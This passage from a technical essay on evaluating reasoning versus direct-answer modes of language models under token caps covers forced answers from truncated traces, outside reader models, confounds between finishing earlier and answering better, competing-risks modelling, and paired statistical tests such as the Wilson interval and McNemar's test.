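The uncompressed version of the same model scored 74.2% when forced to answer after 1,000 tokens. This is surprisingly high, since Nie and colleagues got only 18.0% from the much larger Qwen3-8B on the same benchmark with a cap of 1,024 tokens. The most likely explanation is that *ThinkBit* allowed more working in its forced answers. If a model can write several hundred tokens after its trace closes, the result is closer to a direct answer that uses the trace as notes than to an answer recovered from the trace. The report should therefore state the length limit on forced answers and the exact words that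 the program adds.

Forcing an answer before any reasoning gives a baseline for judging how much an unfinished trace helps. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) starts with this forced answer, then forces another after each step of the trace. If a model gets 50% right with no trace and 55% after 500 tokens of it, the unfinished trace has added little, if anything, to its accuracy.

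Forcing an answer doesn't make a truncated run equivalent to a finished one. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) added an answer marker to every trace that reached the cap, then compared two training methods on the MMLU-Pro benchmark. One method's traces hit the cap 41.9% of the time and the other's 35.5%. The paper warns that its comparison mixes answer quality with truncation rate, and presents the result as only descriptive.

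### Did only reasoning mode need the help?

Nie and colleagues argue that their comparison was generous to reasoning mode. They say Qwen3-8B's reasoning-mode score of 56.9% on GSM8K at 512 tokens would have fallen below 6% "without any extraction support", and that direct-answer mode did not need this support.

Their tables suggest otherwise, because finished runs alone provide 37.0 of the 56.9 points. A score below 6% must therefore leave out most of the correct answers from finished runs, as well as those recovered from truncated ones.

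The figure does match a much stricter rule, which counts only answers with an explicit "Final answer" marker. Only 6.1% of the outputs contained this marker, and 93.8% of those were correct, which gives 5.7%. "Without extraction support" therefore seems to refer to this rule. The next table shows how much the scoring rule changes the score for the same reasoning runs.

| What counts | Accuracy |
|---|---|
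| Answers with an explicit marker; everything else is wrong | 5.7% |
| Finished runs; truncated runs are wrong | 37.0% |
| All runs, using the last number if necessary | 56.9% |
| Answers with an explicit marker; everything else is left out | 93.8% |

The strict rule would apparently lower direct-answer mode's score drastically too. With a cap of 256 tokens, only 0.6% of the direct answers contained the marker, so the mode could score at most 0.6% instead of 87.5%. In a pilot on 200 questions with a cap of 512, the marker appeared in 1.5% of the direct answers and 5.5% of the reasoning outputs, so reasoning mode might have scored higher under the strict rule.

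This is an inference from the published tables, because Nie and colleagues don't report a direct-answer score under the strict rule, or how many direct answers were in boxes and how many needed the last-number rule. Still, it seems safe to conclude that direct-answer mode also depended on something looser than the marker. Reasoning mode gained more from recovery, but the extra help from reading truncated runs was worth at most about 20 points at that cap, not the 50 that a drop to below 6% implies. A count of the answers found by each rule, listed separately for the two modes, would show how much each mode relied on recovery.

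A second problem affects the comparison between model sizes. Nie and colleagues had two recovery methods. One read the output as it stood, and the other gave a reasoning run that hit its token cap up to 32 more tokens to answer. They used the first for the 8B model's main GSM8K results. They seem to have used the second for the 27B model, because its reasoning runs averaged 528 tokens under a cap of 512, and the results list an extra answer pass for 99.3% of them.

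However, different recovery methods can't explain most of the gap between the models. Truncated runs were 31.8% accurate for the 8B model and 17.8% for the 27B. If the 27B's truncated runs had been as accurate as the 8B's, its score would have been about 32% instead of 18.4%, still far below the 8B's 56.9% and the 27B's own 95.5% in direct-answer mode.

The extra tokens also seem to have gone to only one mode in an early sweep on MATH-500. Reasoning runs averaged 544 tokens under a cap of 512, exactly 32 over. Direct answers never averaged more than their cap, although the 512-token cap cut off 57% of them. Giving direct answers the same extra tokens would probably have widened that mode's 34.4-point lead.

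### The test of a reserved answer space

Nie and colleagues also tried to make the comparison fairer by reserving tokens for the answer. In a condition labelled "generous", the model had 512 tokens, with the last 256 reserved for the answer. It scored 56.0%, the same as an ordinary reasoning run with 512 tokens. They conclude that the problem is the poor quality of short traces, not a lack of room for the answer.

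The two conditions match in every column. Both averaged 460 tokens and hit the cap in 62.6% of runs. A 256-token limit on reasoning would have interrupted almost every trace, so identical results are very unlikely. Either the reserved answer space never took effect or the table repeats the ordinary result by mistake, so this row is not evidence about reserving answer space.

By contrast, in another condition in the same table, the model reasoned for 256 tokens, and a separate call with reasoning off then used the trace to answer. This scored 67.6% with an average of 263 generated tokens per question, while ordinary reasoning runs capped at 256 tokens scored 18.0% with an average of 255. The score was nearly 50 points higher with about eight more generated tokens per question, although the second call also had to read the trace.

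Direct-answer mode still did better, scoring 87.0% with 147 tokens, but the result suggests that the unfinished traces were of some use. However, some of the gain may have come from the model answering from the question alone. There was no condition with an equally short answer and no trace to test this.

### Separate answer calls on harder problems

On MATH-500, Nie and colleagues examined 106 problems that direct-answer mode had not finished within 512 tokens. The model then reasoned about each problem, and a 1,024-token cap cut off every trace. Reading an answer from the truncated output gave 10.4% accuracy. A separate answer call raised this to 35.8%, and repeating the process for up to three rounds raised it to 42.5%.

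Longer traces gave the answer call more reasoning to use. On 64 problems where the trace reached 4,096 tokens without finishing, the call raised accuracy from 37.5% to 68.8%. It corrected 22 wrong answers and made two correct ones wrong.

Nie and colleagues attribute the gain to switching out of reasoning mode, because the model would otherwise have used any extra tokens to keep reasoning. They concede that the prompt and the context also changed. As on GSM8K, they did not test the answer call without a trace. But the trace probably helped here, since the model had failed to finish these problems within 512 tokens in direct-answer mode and the answer call usually allowed only 256.

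The details of the answer call also affect the score. The IRIS+ method of Nie and colleagues allows 512 tokens for the answer and tries again if the first reply has no clear answer. It scored 78.8% on MATH-500, while a version with half the token limit and no second try scored 74.0%. A similar improvement to the answer call raised the 27B model's score on 50 problems from 68.0% to 80.0%. Readers therefore need more detail than "we used a separate answer call" to repeat the experiment.

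The report should list the re-read trace separately from the generated tokens. If direct-answer mode hits its cap, it should get the same recovery call with the same limit.

### Using another model as the reader

A second model can help modestly by copying the answer into a standard format. *LogicSkills* (2026), a test of formal logic, used one and audited 100 of its extractions. The audit flagged five as doubtful. A human reviewer found one clear error and one ambiguous case, which suggests an accuracy of 98% to 99%. In the clear error, the model under test had revised its answer halfway through and the extractor had missed the change. The reviewer looked at only ten of the 95 unflagged cases, so there may have been more errors.

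Letting a second model judge whether an answer is correct is riskier. Jo and colleagues tried several graders on Qwen3-32B's answers to open-ended trivia questions from TriviaQA. R1-Llama-8B marked 93.9% of the answers correct, while Qwen3-32B, grading its own answers, marked only 3.1% correct. Manual checks showed that the first grader was biased towards "correct" and the second towards "incorrect". Using the same grader for both modes would not fix this, because such extreme grading hides any real difference between the modes.

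A reader can also choose the final answer itself. Wang, Xue and colleagues tested this in *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) with seven reasoning models on five multiple-choice benchmarks, mostly in science and medicine. They cut each trace at a fixed number of tokens and compared the model's own forced answer with an outside reader's choice. Their main reader was Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe AI that scores a list of options without writing text. They also had OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna score the options in one setup and write a short answer in another.

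| Who answers | No reasoning | Cut at 500 tokens | Cut at 1,500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reasoning model (forced answer) | 53.4% | 65.5% | 71.7% |
| Luna, scoring options | 54.2% | 67.2% | 72.9% |
| Luna, writing an answer | 55.2% | 67.0% | 72.5% |
| Jev | 68.0% | 73.9% | 75.8% |

If a run finished before the cut, every row used its own answer. With the cut at 1,500 tokens, Jev scored 4.1 points higher than forced answers overall and 8.6 points higher on the questions where the cut interrupted the reasoning. Jev was significantly better in 17 of the 35 pairings of model and benchmark, even after a correction for multiple comparisons, and significantly worse in none. It was also slightly cheaper than a forced answer, because its price per token is low and it read only about the last 1,000 tokens of the trace.

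In the control column, where Jev saw none of the reasoning trace, it answered 68.0% of the questions correctly, which is better than the reasoning models' own forced answers after 500 tokens. On GPQA-Diamond, Jev scored 78.3% from the question alone, while forced answers after 1,500 tokens scored 72.9%. Much of Jev's advantage may therefore come from its own ability to answer the questions rather than skill in recovering what another model had worked out.

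Other results in the paper support this interpretation. In 3,455 runs, Jev and both versions of Luna were all wrong when given only the question. When they read the end of the full trace, each got about 34% of these runs right. Jev appears to be no better than Luna at learning from a trace. Wang and colleagues caution that similar percentages don't prove that the readers are equal, and that they can't separate the effects of the model, its training and its interface.

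They did rule out one other explanation, that the length of the trace distracted the models. Forced answers generally used the whole trace, but when both answerers saw only the last 1,000 tokens, Jev still led by 8.0 points on interrupted runs.

How answers were forced may explain part of the gap. For five of the models, the program sent a new request with reasoning off and allowed 48 tokens. For the other two, it closed the trace directly, added "Answer:" and allowed only four tokens. Jev led by 2.9 points over the first group and by 7.2 over the second. The groups contain different models, so the methods may not explain the difference, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that another way of forcing answers might do better.

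Reading a trace can also lead a reader to get a question wrong that it would otherwise have got right. After reading the first 10% of a trace, Jev changed 6.2% of its question-only answers from wrong to right and 3.7% from right to wrong. After the whole trace, the figures were 14.4% and 5.2%. When the reasoning model had finished and given an answer, Jev chose the same option 99.1% of the time, so in those cases it was mostly just reading that answer.

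An instruction can discourage a reader from solving the question on its own. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* tells its reader to rely only on the reasoning provided. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) lets its reader reply "N/A" when the partial trace doesn't settle the answer. Neither measure guarantees that the reader's answer will come only from the trace, so it is still worth testing the reader with the question alone.

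A strong reader can also make reasoning look less useful than it is. When the models were forced to give their own answers, reasoning for up to 1,500 tokens raised their score by 18.3 points (from 53.4% to 71.7%). When Jev chose the answers, the same reasoning raised the score by only 7.8 points (from 68.0% to 75.8%), because Jev could already answer many of the questions without it. The model under test should therefore give its own final answer when modes are being compared. If an outside reader is unavoidable, a very small one is safer.

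## Separating earlier finishing from better answers

Even with the same answer recovery in both modes, one mode can score higher at a tight cap simply because more of its runs have finished. Someone building a product with that cap can rely on this result, but it doesn't tell a researcher which mode reasons better, because it compares finished answers in one mode with interrupted work in the other.

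Comparing only the finished runs can make the problem worse. In Nie and colleagues' GSM8K test with a 512-token cap, this comparison would put reasoning about six points ahead of direct answers, but most of the reasoning runs had not finished, and those that had were probably on the easier questions.

### Finished runs tend to be on easier questions

Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026), in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, give figures that show how strong this selection can be. They let Qwen3-14B reason at length about 500 questions from MMLU-Pro, a ten-option test of knowledge and reasoning, and then cut each trace at several points. If the trace had finished by that point, they kept its answer, and otherwise they forced the model to give one. In the table below, the accuracy of the finished runs is calculated from the other columns.

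| Stopping point | Share unfinished | Accuracy, finished runs | Accuracy, unfinished runs | Accuracy, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 tokens | 80.6% | 92% | 52.4% | 60.0% |
| 2,048 tokens | 31.0% | 80% | 50.3% | 70.8% |
| 8,192 tokens | 5.8% | 78% | 51.7% | 76.6% |

With more reasoning, accuracy over all the runs rises by nearly 17 points, even though it falls among finished runs and stays about the same among unfinished ones. With a later stopping point, harder questions move from the unfinished group to the finished one, so neither column follows the same questions from row to row.

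In *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026) also found that shorter traces went with higher accuracy. They suggest that models write more when they are struggling, though they could not control for question difficulty.

When only finished answers are scored, each mode is scored on its own set of questions. Direct-answer mode may finish nearly all the questions while reasoning mode finishes only the easy ones, which makes reasoning mode look better than it is. *Retrieved but not ranked* (2026), a study of how well systems retrieve material with a similar structure, describes a pilot with a related problem. The output cap cut off 50% to 53% of answers when the model received extra context, but only 38.6% when it didn't. The researchers discarded the pilot, in which one condition had scored 82.9% on complete answers but 63.6%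 overall.

### Four measures

Running both modes on the same questions and recording which runs finish lets the evaluator calculate four separate measures:

- Correct completion is the share of all runs that finish within the cap and give the right answer. Every truncated run counts as a failure.
- Accuracy with forced answers uses the model's own answer if the run finished and a forced answer if it didn't.
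- The both-unfinished gap is the difference in forced-answer accuracy on questions where neither mode finished.
- Final accuracy is the score when every run may finish.

Correct completion suits a product that shows nothing when a run hits the cap. Accuracy with forced answers suits one that can interrupt the model and make it answer. The gap between the modes when both are unfinished comes closest to comparing the quality of their partial reasoning. Final accuracy measures how well each mode does without a deadline.

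In an invented example, an evaluator runs 100 questions in both modes with a cap of 1,000 tokens, forces an answer from every truncated run, and later lets all the runs finish.

| State at the cap (invented data) | Questions | Direct, right at cap | Reasoning, right at cap | Direct, right at end | Reasoning, right at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both modes finished | 40 | 36 | 38 | 36 | 38 |
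| Only direct finished | 45 | 27 | 18 | 27 | 35 |
| Only reasoning finished | 5 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Neither finished | 10 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| Total | 100 | 67 | 63 | 69 | 84 |

Correct completion is 63% for direct answers (36 + 27) and 42% for reasoning (38 + 4). With forced answers, the scores are 67% and 63%, so the lead for direct answers shrinks from 21 points to 4. Where neither mode finished, reasoning leads 3 to 2, a 10-point gap that comes from only one question. Final accuracy is 69% for direct answers and 84% for reasoning.

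The rows also show that the 4-point lead comes entirely from finishing earlier. Direct answers gain nine questions where only they had finished, but lose two where both modes had finished, two where only reasoning had, and one where neither had.

If we counted only finished answers, direct mode would score 63 out of 85 (74%) and reasoning mode 42 out of 45 (93%). On the 40 questions that both modes finished, the scores are 90% and 95%. Most of the apparent 19-point advantage for reasoning therefore comes from comparing different questions.

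### A concise instruction

Carlon and colleagues used measures like these to compare different amounts of reasoning. In one experiment, they told Qwen3-14B: "Use a very concise reasoning strategy. Prioritize reaching a usable answer quickly." They ran the 500 MMLU-Pro questions eight times with this instruction and eight times without it, then matched the runs by question and random seed to get 4,000 pairs.

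| Measure | Stopping point | Ordinary prompt | Concise instruction | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct completion | 512 | 18.2% | 31.9% | +13.8 (11.6 to 16.0) |
| Accuracy with forced answers | 512 | 59.7% | 63.5% | +3.8 (2.1 to 5.6) |
| Both unfinished | 512 | 45.4% | 48.2% | +2.7 (0.6 to 5.0) |
| Correct completion | 2,048 | 58.0% | 65.6% | +7.6 (5.8 to 9.5) |
| Accuracy with forced answers | 2,048 | 72.1% | 73.1% | +1.0 (−0.4 to 2.4) |
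| Both unfinished | 2,048 | 40.1% | 40.5% | +0.5 (−4.8 to 5.5) |

At 512 tokens, the instruction raised correct completion by nearly 14 points but accuracy with forced answers by less than 4. Many of the runs it helped to finish were on questions that the ordinary run would have answered correctly if interrupted. A product that can force answers would therefore gain much less from the instruction than one that can't.

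The gains of 3.8 and 2.7 points come from slightly different procedures. For the 3.8-point gain, each unfinished run kept its own prompt when the model was forced to answer, so the concise instruction could also affect that answer. For the 2.7-point gain, the model saw the ordinary prompt in both conditions, and only the partial traces differed. Under this second procedure, the overall gain was 3.1 points. Pairs in which neither run had finished contributed 1.7 points, and pairs in which only the concise run had finished contributed 1.5. The instruction seems to have helped about equally by making the model finish sooner and by improving its unfinished work.

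Comparing only pairs in which both runs are unfinished still involves some selection, because the instruction affects which runs remain unfinished. A concise run still going at 512 tokens may be unusually long for its question, while the ordinary run paired with it may be of typical length. Carlon and colleagues therefore treat this measure as a diagnostic and not as their main result.

In another test, telling the model its token limit was a poor substitute for enforcing a cap. On GPQA Diamond, only 1.9% of runs stayed within an announced limit of 512 tokens. The median trace was about 3,740 tokens with that limit and 3,925 with an announced limit of 16,384. The prompt shortened typical traces by 12% to 17%, but accuracy at the same stopping point changed little and in no consistent direction. Someone who looked only at trace length could easily have mistaken this for more efficient reasoning.

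### Low effort against high effort

Carlon and colleagues also compared the effort levels of two gpt-oss models. For each question, they cut the high-effort trace at the length where the low- or medium-effort trace ended, then compared the answers. The lower effort level led by 14.5 to 26.3 points in all eight comparisons.

This design favours lower effort, because the lower-effort run has always finished and the high-effort run almost never has. To measure how much of the lead came from finishing, every run was also stopped at 512 tokens and the pairs were divided by which runs had finished. The next table gives lower effort's lead in percentage points. The 512-token totals are sums of the published parts, which include small contributions from pairs where both runs, or only the high-effort run, had finished.

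| Comparison with high effort | Lead at lower effort's length | Lead at 512 tokens | Part from pairs where only lower effort finished | Part from pairs where neither finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20b, GPQA Diamond, low | 14.5 | 10.6 | 11.8 | −1.0 |
| 20b, GPQA Diamond, medium | 17.4 | 5.3 | 3.4 | 1.9 |
| 20b, MMLU-Pro, low | 20.9 | 4.6 | 6.2 | −0.1 |
| 20b, MMLU-Pro, medium | 18.0 | 2.8 | 3.4 | −0.3 |
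| 120b, GPQA Diamond, low | 23.6 | 19.0 | 15.8 | 3.2 |
| 120b, GPQA Diamond, medium | 23.6 | 7.5 | 5.6 | 1.9 |
| 120b, MMLU-Pro, low | 26.3 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 0.4 |
| 120b, MMLU-Pro, medium | 24.2 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 0.0 |

Earlier finishing accounts for most of low effort's lead at 512 tokens in every row. Where neither run had finished, the differences were small and mixed in direction, and none was clearly different from zero. These results give little reason to think that low effort produces better reasoning token for token. When every run had enough tokens to finish, high effort could be more accurate.

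The model also came close to ruling out the correct option more often in lower-effort runs, which accuracy doesn't measure. Carlon and colleagues found that in 21% to 36% of the completed lower-effort runs, the model gave the correct option a probability below 1 in 10,000, compared with 0.2% to 12% of the interrupted high-effort runs. This would matter to a developer who sends uncertain answers to a human, because confident mistakes would not be reviewed. Carlon and colleagues recommend reporting the model's option probabilities separately from accuracy.

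### Checking that forced answers depend on the trace

Two of the four measures rely on forced answers, so it is worth checking whether the model uses the partial trace to produce them. Carlon and colleagues replaced each cut-off trace with an equally long piece from a trace for a different question. Accuracy fell by 17.8 points for Qwen3-14B (from 52% to 34%) and by 18.1 points for gpt-oss-20b (from 39% to 21%).

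That drop probably overstates how much the real traces helped, because coherent reasoning about the wrong question can mislead a model. With random tokens in place of the trace, the two models scored 39% and 31%. Compared with that control, the real traces raised the scores by about 13 and 8 points. Both controls support the conclusion that the forced answers draw on reasoning about the particular question.

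The check follows earlier work by Ballon and colleagues, who tested five models with traces cut at every tenth of their length. Complete traces raised accuracy by 18 to 33 points over no reasoning, while traces from other questions changed it by −18 to +3 points. Cutting by percentage works well for studying how an answer develops, but it can't show what happens at a deadline, since half of one trace may be ten times as long as half of another.

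Ballon and colleagues also found a fault that only this kind of check would reveal. Qwen3-8B put a boxed answer in 27% of its traces, which biased its forced answers towards option A, and its accuracy fell over the last 10% of the trace. A simple safeguard is to also force answers from finished traces and compare them with the answers the model gave on its own. In Carlon and colleagues' tests, the two agreed at least 98.3% of the time.

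### Right, wrong or unfinished

*Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (Jiang, Fang and Yu, 2026) treats finishing and correctness as parts of one process. After any given number of tokens, a run has finished correctly, finished incorrectly or not finished. In one example, Qwen3-8B had to find the smallest odd prime factor of 2019⁸ + 1, which is 97. One run gave the right answer after 1,478 tokens, another gave the wrong answer, 353, after 3,032, and a third was still testing small primes when it reached the 4,096-token cap.

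The method, CRATER, borrows from medical statistics. Patients in a study may die of different causes, which statisticians call competing risks, and the records of patients still alive when the study ends are called censored. Here the competing risks are finishing with a correct answer and finishing with an incorrect one, and a truncated run is censored. We know that it needed more than 4,096 tokens, but not whether it would have ended correctly.

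The method starts from two hazards. The correct-finish hazard, h₁(t), is the rate at which runs still going after t tokens finish correctly, and h₂(t) is the same rate for incorrect finishes. For example, if 60 runs are still going at 500 tokens, and 12 of them finish correctly and 6 incorrectly over the next 100 tokens, the rates over that stretch are 20% and 10%. Both counts are divided by 60, rather than by the original number of runs, because a run that has already finished can't finish again.

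The hazards determine the share of runs still unfinished at t tokens:

S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ [h₁(u) + h₂(u)] du)

The share that has finished correctly (k = 1) or incorrectly (k = 2) adds up the finishes along the way:

Fₖ(t) = ∫₀ᵗ S(u) hₖ(u) du

The three shares F₁, F₂ and S always sum to 1, and F₁ is the probability of correct completion by t tokens.

To estimate the hazards, Jiang and colleagues choose the curves that make the recorded runs most likely. A run that finished at T tokens contributes S(T) × hₖ(T), the chance of lasting that long multiplied by the rate of finishing in that way. A truncated run contributes only S(4,096), so it counts as evidence that runs can be long but not as a right or wrong answer.

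Each hazard depends on the question and the model. An embedding program turns the question into 4,096 numbers, and the main version of the method condenses these to ten that reflect subject and difficulty. Each model has its own pair of curves over the token count, made of joined straight segments on a logarithmic scale. A penalty on changes of slope keeps the curves from fitting noise.

Jiang and colleagues tested ten models on 2,787 competition problems, with ten runs per model and problem. They fitted the method on about half of the problems and tested it on the rest. Its average squared error in predicting correct and incorrect finishes was 0.091, compared with 0.100 for a baseline that ignored both the question and how the hazards change with length. That is a useful but modest improvement of about 9%.

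They also used the predictions to choose a model and a cap for each new question. The best version cut the average cost by 53% compared with always using Gemma4-31B, the most accurate model, at the full cap. Correct completion fell from 97.3% to 96.4%. A simpler method that looked up similar questions saved 44% with almost the same accuracy. The prices were hypothetical. Most choices kept the full cap, so the saving came largely from choosing cheaper models.

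An evaluator may find the counts behind the method more useful than the predictions. The table shows results for three of the models on the 1,387 test problems. The last column gives the score each model would have had if every truncated run had eventually reached the right answer.

| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Unfinished | Accuracy, finished runs | Highest possible score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
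| Qwen3.5 9B | 88.2% | 2.1% | 9.7% | 97.7% | 97.9% |
| Qwen3 14B | 87.3% | 11.7% | 0.9% | 88.2% | 88.3% |
| Gemma4 31B | 97.3% | 2.4% | 0.3% | 97.6% | 97.6% |

The two Qwen models have almost the same score but fail in different ways. Qwen3.5 9B's failures are mostly runs that hit the token cap, so a higher cap could raise its score by up to nearly ten points. Qwen3 14B mostly fails by giving wrong answers, and a higher cap could add at most one point. On finished runs alone, Qwen3.5 9B is as accurate as Gemma4 31B, but Gemma4 31B's share of correct answers within the cap was nine points higher.

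Jiang and colleagues ran all ten models with reasoning mode off, so their results compare models, not modes. The method could also treat the two modes of one model as separate configurations, each with its own hazards. For a comparison on a fixed set of questions with one shared cap, though, an evaluator can get the three curves without fitting hazards, by counting the correct, incorrect and unfinished runs at each token count. The fitted model becomes useful for predicting results on new questions. Neither approach can show what would have happened beyond the highest cap.

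### Leaving out invalid answers

Many evaluators drop runs that produce no usable answer and report accuracy on the rest. Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados did this in the main results of *Does Every Instance Count Equally?* (2026) but also published the figures for all runs, so readers can see the effect of dropping the others. They gave models 2,000 short items, such as film-review snippets, and asked which of two labels was more common. A run was invalid if it gave no readable answer, usually because it hit the cap or broke the required format.

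| Model and output cap | Invalid runs | Accuracy, valid runs | Accuracy, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, 20,000 tokens | 33.7% | 75.5% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, 100,000 tokens | 1.1% | 74.2% | 73.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 20,000 tokens | 88.9% | 78.6% | 9.3% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus, 20,000 tokens | 0.0% | 75.2% | 75.2% |

Raising the cap from 20,000 to 100,000 tokens adds 23 points to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's score over all runs, but appears to have no effect on its score over valid runs alone. The valid-only score at 20,000 tokens happened to predict the score at 100,000 well, which suggests that the runs that finished only under the higher cap were almost as accurate as the others. An evaluator could not have known this without testing the higher cap. On MMLU-Pro, by contrast, the runs that finished early were far more accurate than the rest.

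Valid-only scoring also puts DeepSeek-V4-Pro ahead of Qwen3.6-Plus, although DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave a valid answer in only about 30 of 270 runs. Chen and colleagues note this small sample and left the model out of their later experiments.

Qwen3.6-Plus had no invalid runs because its settings reserved 20 tokens for an answer. When it used up its reasoning tokens, it had to answer anyway. This happened in 14% of its runs, which were 56.4% accurate, compared with 78.4% for its other runs. The valid-only scores therefore include interrupted runs for this model but exclude them for the other models. If a comparison reserved answer tokens for one mode and not the other, the same mismatch could determine which mode appeared better.

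According to *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026), comparing the two modes is meaningful only if they produce answers at comparable rates. This condition is sensible for claims about the quality of reasoning, but it is too strict for someone with a real deadline, who also needs to measure failures to answer in time. The paper could meet this condition because its cap was 32,768 tokens and at least 92.9% of the outputs in every test had a usable answer.

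If a few runs remain unfinished, the evaluator can report a range of possible scores instead of dropping those runs. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026), a test of how models handle preferences, had 185 truncated responses out of 8,640. It counted them as failures in the main score, then recalculated the score with all of them counted as right. When comparing two modes, the evaluator can get the widest range by counting one mode's missing answers as right and the other's as wrong, then swapping them. If the same mode leads both times, the missing answers can't change which mode leads.

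Rerunning the truncated questions with a higher cap narrows the range but can introduce bias. Wang and colleagues replaced truncated runs with new runs limited to 64,000 tokens, and they caution that this is not equivalent to giving every run that limit from the start. With random sampling, a run that got stuck in a loop gets a second attempt, but a run that finished with a wrong answer does not. Continuing the saved trace from where it stopped avoids this bias, if the software allows it.

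## Putting an interval and a paired test on the difference

After deciding how to score unfinished runs, the evaluator has a list of each mode's right and wrong answers to the same questions. One mode will nearly always be a little ahead, so the evaluator needs to know how large the lead might be on similar questions and whether chance alone could have produced it. Many researchers skip this step. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, cites a survey of over 400 benchmark papers in which only 16% reported any statistics.

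*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a much larger, unseen pool, and the score as an estimate of accuracy on that pool. The methods below make the same assumption, which is only roughly true of most benchmarks because people choose the questions deliberately.

### An interval for one score

A good method for 95% confidence intervals produces ranges that contain the true accuracy in about 95% of repeated tests. The Wilson interval is a sensible default when each answer is scored as right or wrong.

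Suppose the true accuracy is p. On n independent questions, the observed score p̂ varies around p with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). In about 95% of tests, it lands within z = 1.96 standard deviations of p. The Wilson interval contains every value of p for which the observed score is that close:

|p̂ − p| ≤ z√(p(1 − p)/n)

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic inequality in p. Its solutions are the two ends of the interval:

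p = [p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

For example, Nie and colleagues' IRIS method, a simpler version of their IRIS+, solved 370 of the 500 MATH-500 problems, or 74.0%. The middle of the interval is (0.740 + 0.0038) / 1.0077 = 73.8%, and the part after the ± sign is 3.8 points. This gives an interval from 70.0% to 77.7%, which matches the interval they report.

A simpler and more common formula, p̂ ± 1.96√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), estimates the standard deviation from the observed score. Here it gives almost the same result, 70.2% to 77.8%. But for a model that answers all 20 questions correctly, it gives an interval of zero width at 100%, as if the model could never make a mistake. The Wilson interval for that model is 83.9% to 100%.

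### An interval for the difference

Separate intervals for the two modes ignore the fact that both answered the same questions. To use that information, give each question a value of 1 if only the first mode got it right, −1 if only the second did, and 0 if they were both right or both wrong. The average of these values is the difference in accuracy. If b questions have a value of 1 and c have a value of −1, then

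difference = (b − c) / n

The variance of a set of numbers is the average of their squares minus the square of their average. Each discordant item has a square of 1 and every other question has a square of 0, so the average square is (b + c)/n. Subtracting the squared difference gives the variance for one question. Dividing by n gives the variance of the average, and its square root is the standard error:

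standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

The 95% interval is the difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) uses this formula to compare models before and after extra training.

Nie and colleagues, for example, compared IRIS+ with TOWN+ on MATH-500. Both methods try a direct answer first and then reasoning, but TOWN+ has no separate call to write an answer from an unfinished trace. The published totals and discordant counts are enough to calculate the counts for all four outcomes.

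| | TOWN+ right | TOWN+ wrong |
|---|---|---|
| IRIS+ right | 331 | 63 |
| IRIS+ wrong | 31 | 75 |

IRIS+ leads by 32 questions, or 6.4 points. The standard error is √(94 − 32²/500) / 500, or 1.9 points, so the paired interval is 2.6 to 10.2 points.

If the two methods had answered different sets of 500 questions, the variances of the two scores would add, giving a standard error of 2.7 points and an interval of 1.1 to 11.7. Pairing halves the variance, so an unpaired comparison would need about 1,000 questions for each method to be as precise.

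Pairing helps when the same questions tend to be hard for both methods, because that shared difficulty cancels out in the difference. If the two scores have equal variances, the share of the variance that pairing removes equals the correlation between them. The correlation between IRIS+ and TOWN+ is 0.50, which fits the halving. Miller works through an example that also has a correlation of 0.5. By Miller's formula, pairing should cut the variance in that example by half, from 1/6 to 1/12, but Miller reports a cut of a third, to 1/9.

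The gain from pairing can be much larger or smaller than this. The next table shows the results of both formulas for four comparisons for which Nie and colleagues published discordant counts. Differences and intervals are in percentage points.

| Comparison | Questions | Only first right | Only second right | Difference | Paired interval | Unpaired interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-round IRIS and direct answers, GSM8K | 1,319 | 54 | 9 | 3.4 | 2.2 to 4.6 | 1.0 to 5.8 |
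| IRIS+ and TOWN+, MATH-500 | 500 | 63 | 31 | 6.4 | 2.6 to 10.2 | 1.1 to 11.7 |
| IRIS+ and a vote over five direct answers, MATH-500 | 500 | 51 | 40 | 2.2 | −1.5 to 5.9 | −3.0 to 7.4 |
| Direct answers and reasoning, GSM8K | 1,319 | 403 | 109 | 22.3 | 19.1 to 25.4 | 19.2 to 25.4 |

Pairing helps most in the first row, because three-round IRIS keeps the direct answer for 89% of the questions. It makes no difference in the last row, which compares direct answers capped at 256 tokens with reasoning capped at 512, in a run where reasoning scored 65.2%. Reasoning mode correctly answered 65% of the questions that direct-answer mode got right and 66% of those it got wrong, so the two modes' mistakes were almost unrelated. Perhaps reasoning mode's mistakes depended mainly on which traces the cap cut off.

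*Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness* reports paired standard errors between 18% and 91% of the unpaired ones. An evaluator should use the paired formula even when it reduces the standard error only slightly, because it is correct for two modes that answered the same questions. If one mode tended to fail on questions the other got right, the unpaired interval would be too narrow.

### The exact McNemar test

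The interval estimates the size of the difference. McNemar's test uses only the discordant items, which one mode gets right and the other gets wrong, because the remaining items favour neither mode. It gives the probability that chance would split the discordant items at least this unevenly if the two modes were equally accurate.

If the modes are equally accurate, a discordant item is as likely to favour one as the other, like the toss of a fair coin. Let m be the number of discordant items and k the smaller of the two counts. The chance that a given mode wins k or fewer of the m items is the number of ways this can happen divided by 2ᵐ, the number of possible sequences of wins. Either mode could have been the one with fewer wins, so the test doubles this chance:

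p = 2 × [C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, k)] / 2ᵐ

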